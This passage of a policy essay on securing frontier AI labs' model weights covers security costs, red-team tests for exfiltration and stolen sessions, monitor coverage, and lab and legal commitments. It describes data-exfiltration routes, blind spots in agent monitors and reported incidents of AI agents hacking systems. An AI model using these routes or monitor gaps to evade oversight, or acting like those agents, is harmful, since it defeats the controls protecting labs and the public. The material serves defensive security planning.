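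A lab can reduce this cost by letting approved outsiders work on its computers through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. It can also publish a list of what staff may share and answer other requests within a few days. These channels won't help an employee who thinks management is hiding a danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls for Congress to put such protection into law.

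### Is the security worth the lost productivity?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who disagreed sharply about measures that would slow work and change a lab's culture. Both sides mostly accepted that the security need was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense for a particular organization. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states.

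In RAND's first report (2024), on weights, experts disagreed about the costs. Some said a lab could limit outgoing data without much trouble for legitimate users, while others expected severe harm. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The two reports covered different assets, so they don't show that experts have since come to agree on the costs.

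#### A break-even estimate

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees and its security rules take 30 minutes of each person's eight-hour day. The lab loses one-sixteenth of its working time, or the work of 125 full-time employees. If each employee's work is worth $1 million a year, the rules cost the lab $125 million a year.

Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $10 billion. The rules are worth their cost if they reduce the yearly chance of a theft by at least $125 million ÷ $10 billion, or 1.25 percentage points. If the chance without them is 10% a year, they would have to cut it by an eighth. If it is only 1%, even eliminating the risk would not justify the cost.

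| Staff affected | Time lost per day | Value of a person's year | Loss from a theft | Yearly cost | Necessary cut in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 minutes | $1 million | $10 billion | $125 million | 1.25 points |
| 2,000 | 10 minutes | $1 million | $10 billion | $42 million | 0.42 points |
| 2,000 | 2 hours | $1 million | $10 billion | $500 million | 5 points |
| 200 | 2 hours | $1 million | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.5 points |
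| 2,000 | 30 minutes | $3 million | $10 billion | $375 million | 3.75 points |
| 2,000 | 30 minutes | $1 million | $1 billion | $125 million | 12.5 points |
| 2,000 | 30 minutes | $1 million | $100 billion | $125 million | 0.125 points |

The value of what a thief could take matters most, because plausible estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred. The number of people affected matters second most. Having 200 people each lose two hours a day costs less than half as much as having everyone lose 30 minutes a day, which favors putting only the most sensitive work on an isolated network.

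Computing costs can exceed the cost of lost time. If the same lab runs $1 billion of inference a year, monitoring like OpenAI's adds $200 million to its costs, and the security must then cut the risk of theft by 3.25 percentage points, up from 1.25, to justify the expense. Nobody can measure such small changes in the risk of theft by a state, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. But to do the calculation, each side has to state what it thinks a theft would cost and how likely one is.

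### Years of preparation

A lab can't buy the highest level of security, SL5, when it first notices a threat. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible then and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. SecurityWeek noted that year that the measures could take five years to put in place, which would mean 2029. The SL5 Task Force has a similar goal of making labs ready by 2028 or 2029.

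Several of the slowest steps, such as adding security features to chips, depend on other organizations. Shielded buildings need specialist construction and official approval. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL5 to take longer than any other level, partly because a lab also has to vet its staff and set up separate suppliers for different compartments. They recommend that labs start these steps early, even if they never activate the full level.

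The Task Force's target of activating SL5 within six months assumes that all this preparation is complete. In those six months, an intruder already inside could copy out almost all of a two-terabyte model, even if outbound traffic were limited to 1 megabit per second.

The schedule may also be too slow for the case the Task Force worries about most, a lab whose AI systems can do research by themselves. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks that on the current path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

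Labs could protect finished models sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that only run trained models and says builders could start now with proven technology. These facilities have fixed software and few connections, and hardly anyone can enter them. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not help a researcher who needs to change a model every day.

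Shared standards would save each lab from designing everything itself. A July workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a data center framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Does a careful lab fall behind?

If only one lab accepts these costs, it may lose customers and researchers to a faster rival. The Next Web reported that just before OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said market pressure would partly determine how long OpenAI's effort lasted.

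Even a modest burden can matter in a close race. If research slows in proportion to the 30 minutes lost each day, a year's work takes 12.8 months, a delay of a little over three weeks. A lab one month ahead of its rival would lose most of its lead. The real delay may be smaller, because research often has to wait for chips, and AI agents can work while people sleep.

One reply is that a theft can also erase a lab's lead. Fist and colleagues estimate that America leads China in AI by roughly eight months. If a theft would erase that whole lead, a security program that delays a lab by 0.8 months a year has to reduce the yearly risk of theft by 10 percentage points to break even. If everyone loses two hours a day to the program, the delay grows to four months a year and the required reduction grows to 50 percentage points.

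The time lost to strict security across a whole lab is therefore much harder to justify than the money spent on it. The reply is also stronger for the country than for the company, because a lab that protects its weights from China can still lose its customers to an American competitor that doesn't.

Weak security also causes delays. OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its research systems while important work waited. A lab that has separated its networks can shut down one part after a break-in and keep the rest running. Without that separation, the security team may hesitate to stop an expensive training run, a problem that the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also raises.

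Preparing for the full rules also slows a lab less than working under them every day. Nevo relies on this difference in proposing that the US develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later when to use them. The lab still pays for equipment it may never need, but its researchers keep their ordinary tools in the meantime.

OpenAI released a new frontier model about three months after announcing its slowdown, so a short pause did not stop it from competing. This offers only limited reassurance, because its controls fell far short of SL5 and nobody knows what it would have released without them.

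Common rules would be the best answer to the objection, because no lab could gain by skipping them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international tools to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for tools to coordinate the pace between labs and countries, according to Forlini. A security standard might be easier to agree on than controls on pace, because each lab benefits somewhat from its own protection even if others cheat.

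### The case for government help

Nevo argues that labs will spend too little on security even if they judge their own interests correctly, because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft or sabotage. For example, a foreign government might hide a flaw in a model to exploit during a war, and the flaw would not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

Suppose a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else another $40 billion, and a security program costing $125 million a year would cut the yearly risk of theft by half a percentage point. The program would save the lab only $50 million a year on average, so the lab has no financial reason to pay for it, even though it would save society as a whole $250 million a year, twice its cost.

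A government could close this gap by requiring the security or paying for part of it. Nevo proposes that US agencies begin with a feasibility study and a small facility that runs models but doesn't train large ones. The agencies and private companies would then build full-scale SL5 data centers together. The government would own these centers, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Fist and colleagues also want agencies to write guidelines for SL4 and SL5 and test them in a government facility.

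Thiergart suggests rewarding labs that reach a high security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Earlier connections to the power grid could also be a valuable reward. The Institute for Progress' *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* notes that new data centers are stuck waiting for them. For a lab in that queue, connecting sooner might make up for several weeks of research lost to security rules.

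Some kinds of help are hard to buy. A private company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5, and suggest classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Nevo also wants faster clearances for key employees so that agencies can warn them about specific threats.

Government help would have its own drawbacks. Official vetting could exclude foreign researchers whom a lab can't replace. If the government owned the building where a model runs, it would have more power over who may use the model. A lab that depends on such a facility would also find it harder to refuse a government request it considers dangerous.

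## Checking whether a lab is secure enough

A lab can buy all the right controls and still have gaps between them. OpenAI had settings that would have blocked the malicious TanStack packages, but hadn't yet applied them to two laptops. A lab's staff can find such gaps by attacking its systems themselves. Outsiders have to rely mostly on what the lab publishes, what the law requires it to disclose, and a few expert estimates.

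### Four tests a lab can run

#### One stolen chat session

The lab hires an attack team and gives it a copy of one employee's chat session token. Almost nobody else at the lab knows about the test. Skipping the break-in leaves more time to study what an intruder could do with a stolen session, which the lab needs to know because someone will eventually steal one. For about four weeks, the testers read, search, message colleagues and give tasks to AI agents, as a real intruder would. They record when they took each step and what new access it gave them. They never open the real weights. The lab puts a harmless marked file in each sensitive place, and a tester who opens it has shown that an intruder could get in there.

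The lab should test the accounts it worries about most, such as those of a research lead, an IT support worker, a supplier's guest and an engineer whose coding agent has many connectors, rather than choosing accounts at random. If 5% of accounts have some route to the weights, a test of 20 randomly chosen accounts would miss every such route 36% of the time.

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI was an unplanned version of this test, although the researchers started without even a chat session.

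#### A dummy file the size of the weights

The next test assumes that intruders have already taken over a computer beside the weights. The lab fills a two-terabyte file with random numbers, which no compression program can shrink, and stores it under the same permissions as the real weights. Testers get administrator control of one computer beside the file and try to get the file out. They try sending it directly, splitting it among several computers, hiding pieces in the model's answers, and using the backup, logging and update services that people tend to forget. Someone should also try to walk out with a copy on a drive.

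The testers can detect a failure before the whole file has left. An outbound limit of 10 kilobits per second lets out at most 108 megabytes a day. If the testers' computer outside has received more than that after 24 hours, either the limit doesn't work or there is another exit. The lab should also compare the amount that arrived with the amount its own meters recorded, because a difference means data left by a route nobody was measuring.

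#### False credentials in chat

To test its alarms, the lab posts fake passwords and cloud keys where real ones often appear, such as in a thread about an outage. The fakes don't give access to anything, but any attempt to use one alerts the security team. Anthropic's public log of its safety policy (2026) includes a similar plan from October 2024 to set up fake model weights and watch for anyone who touches them.

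The lab should measure separately how quickly it detects a breach and how quickly it responds, because it may be fast at one and slow at the other. When contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models in the spring of 2026, the company shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the access path had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

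False keys are much better at detecting intruders when a chat system contains few real ones. Suppose an archive holds 40 real keys and 10 false ones. An intruder who can't tell them apart and tries five has about a 31% chance of avoiding every false key. If the lab first removes 30 of the real keys, that chance drops below 2%. A careful spy may read the research discussions and never try a key, so the testers should also open hundreds of unfamiliar channels and see whether anyone notices.

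#### Who and what has access

A lab can review access to its weights without staging an attack. It lists every person, machine account, agent and connector that can read the weights. It then adds everyone who could give themselves that access, which usually makes the list much longer. These additions include administrators who can change permissions and engineers who can alter a program that reads the weights.

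For each entry, the reviewer finds out who is responsible for it, when the access was last used and what would stop working without it. The reviewer also compares the list with the log of who opened the weights. Old entries that nobody owns are especially dangerous, as Microsoft learned from its forgotten test application. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, but it doesn't give the number before or after.

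#### Passing and failing

No public standard sets pass marks for these tests, so the time limits below are judgments. The limits are short because an intruder can copy years of chat in minutes.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen chat session | Testers see only that employee's channels and lose the session within an hour | Testers reach a repository, a build system or a second person's account |
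| Dummy weights | No more data arrives outside than the limit allows, and staff notice the attempt | More data arrives, or nobody notices |
| False credentials | Someone cuts off the session within 15 minutes of the first use, even at night | The alarm stays silent or waits until morning |
| Access review | Every entry has an owner and a current need, and the log matches the list | Accounts without owners, or people in the log who aren't on the list |

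Most labs would probably fail at least one of these the first time. After each repair, the testers should repeat the step that worked, then look for a way around the repair.

### What a pass says about states

Passing a security test shows only that the testers didn't find a weakness in the time they had. Five testers working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks. By RAND's figures, an OC4 operation has about 170 times as much labor, and an OC5 operation lasting two years has about 3,500 times as much.

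Hired testers also obey the law, so they don't bribe employees, threaten their families or break into the company that runs the chat service. And they can try only the methods they know. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo say that a researcher showed in 1985 that signals from digital equipment reveal what it is processing. Many states had been spying this way since the Second World War. A test team in 1980 could have approved a building that several governments were able to spy on from outside. Lahav and Nevo also point to a Chinese law that requires companies to report newly discovered software flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

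A lab can make its tests more realistic by giving the testers things a state could steal or buy, such as control of the chat vendor's server and the help of one employee. The dummy-file test benefits most from this. If testers with full control of the computers still can't get the file out, how a real intruder might get in matters less. But the testers could have missed a way out that only an intelligence service knows how to use, so even this result is weak evidence of security against OC5.

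### Continuous testing by AI models

A lab changes its code and permissions every day, but a test team may visit only twice a year. In *The Defender's Window*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brockman explains that the company now uses its models to look for attack paths continuously. The models search for software flaws, wrong settings, accounts with too many permissions and unintended links between systems. They also keep checking "security invariants", which are properties that OpenAI believes always hold. Anthropic gives the example of an automatic test that confirms two computers can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to.

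The main benefit is speed. A mistake that appears at a random time between yearly tests stays open for six months on average, but a daily test could catch it within a day. Models can also do the tedious work of listing small flaws. Brockman had one examine his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 problems. Many were probably harmless individually, but attackers often combine several flaws like these.

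OpenAI hasn't published how many attack paths its models miss. A lab could measure this by secretly creating 50 harmless gaps and counting how many the models find. Anthropic ran a related early test of a model that watches its coding agents for harmful actions. The model caught 91% of 187 simulated cases.

A high score in such a test means little if the monitor covers only a small part of the real activity. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic ran one monitor on only 0.2% of a certain kind of internal traffic, and that the hacking incidents behind its raised risk rating took place in that kind of traffic. A monitor that caught 91% of the harmful actions it checked, but checked only 0.2% of them, would catch about one in 550. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, says that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for about three months. Anthropic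 found it in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. It has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents.

Copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw, so a lab still needs human testers. In early 2026, an employee of METR, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. AI testers can also do damage, so a model that is good at finding attack paths needs firm limits on what it may access, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't edit.

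### What the labs promise

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's promises to protect model weights have become less strict since early 2025. Its earlier policy required it to check, before releasing a sufficiently dangerous model, that the weights were highly protected against non-state attackers. That standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but in May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general.

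The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its existing protections. For AI that can automate research, the policy recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but Anthropic says it can't commit to that level independently of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful labs paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It does promise to delay its own work if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

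In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets a public goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It has redacted parts of the roadmap, so outsiders may have trouble telling whether the unfinished items are the important ones.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists encryption of weights, approval by several people, monitoring, restricted outgoing traffic for running models, and external testing. It doesn't specify what level of attacker these measures are meant to stop.

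The document adds to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last fully revised in April 2025, which requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capabilities, and also during development if a model reaches "Critical". A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that nobody could work out a security level from principles like these. The same objection applies to the 2026 list, because a lab at SL2 and a lab at SL4 could both truthfully say that they encrypt weights and hire testers. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

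In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate that research. Like Anthropic, it presents these as levels the whole field should reach, and it doesn't claim to have reached them.

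| Lab | Version | What it says about weights | Attackers it aims to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Maintain or improve current protections; SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry | Most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | A list of controls, with tests by outsiders | No grade named |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | SL2 to SL4 recommended, depending on what the model can do | Implied by the RAND level |

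None of the three sets a security standard for workplace chat or for algorithmic insights, so a lab could keep every promise in the table and still have its best algorithmic insights stolen through one chat account. Anthropic came closest to setting one in its October 2024 plans, which it described as non-binding, by proposing to control which employees could see its training techniques.

### What the law requires

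The EU's AI Act requires companies to give their most capable general-purpose models, and the physical infrastructure they run on, an adequate level of cybersecurity. A voluntary EU code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how a company can meet this duty. A company that follows the code must state which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The company must also restrict access to unreleased weights, encrypt them, screen staff and have outsiders test its security. If someone steals the weights, it has five days to report the theft to the AI Office.

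Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies that break the rules. These are the strongest powers any outside body has to check the labs covered here, although the code doesn't direct the experts to use tests like the four above.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. A large developer has to publish how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer, and then do what it published. The law sets no minimum level of security and requires no outside audit. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the rules it published, for up to $1 million per violation. The law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of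 that revenue.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a model without the developer having to report it. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested counting any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

Neither the code nor SB 53 sets rules for chat tools. An explanatory passage in the AI Act mentions securing algorithms as well as weights, but it doesn't create a separate duty.

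### Estimates of the labs' present level

Nobody has published grades for the frontier labs based on tests. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 work, while others were much further behind. She works with the labs' security teams, but this was her personal judgment, and it is a year and a half old.

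More recently, in August 2026, Anthropic said that no frontier developer can reliably stop state attackers. This is quite credible about Anthropic itself, because the company knows its own systems well and gains nothing by admitting a weakness in them, but it knows less about its rivals. If the statement is right, no lab has reached SL4. Anthropic doesn't claim to meet all of SL3 either, since RAND intends that level to stop insiders and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its claims.

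The labs have probably improved since Thiergart's estimate. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. But AI has made attackers faster, so a lab can add controls and still be no harder to break into.

Earlier judgments of labs' security are now mainly of historical interest. In June 2024, the consulting firm Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that insiders at leading labs had described very weak security, including people working on laptops at Starbucks. One insider recalled a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no similar model had appeared in China, although a thief could have kept a stolen model secret.

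### How much should a lab publish?

Labs have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker who knows which traffic a monitor skips can hide in that traffic. Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring from its public report, partly to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. A list of the people who can approve access to the model weights would help a spy find someone to recruit.

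But secrecy also hides poor security, and the public bears part of the risk. Certifications and audits only partly solve this problem. OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, neither of which involves a simulated attack by a state. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has an organized process for managing security risks. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an auditor checks over several months whether the company's controls worked as it described.

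Anthropic's written policy is better. It allows an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company to read an almost complete version of its risk report, then publish an opinion on the reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified. However, the policy requires this review only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested a review of the August 2026 report but did not, according to thezvi. Anthropic also commissions a third party to check roughly once a year whether it followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

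Some facts would inform the public without helping an attacker much. Once it had fixed the weaknesses a test found, a lab could publish the date of the test, what access the testers started with, how far they got and how long the security team took to notice. Even the limit on outbound data may be safe to publish if it is strict enough, since a thief gains little from learning that copying the model would take 51 years. If the limit allows a copy in two days, the lab has a reason to keep it secret, but lowering it is more important.

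The lab shouldn't choose the testers alone, because it could hire a friendly team and give them an easy starting point. A regulator could choose them instead, read the full results in a secure room, and publish a short verdict that names the grade of attacker the testers imitated. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them and what they may see.
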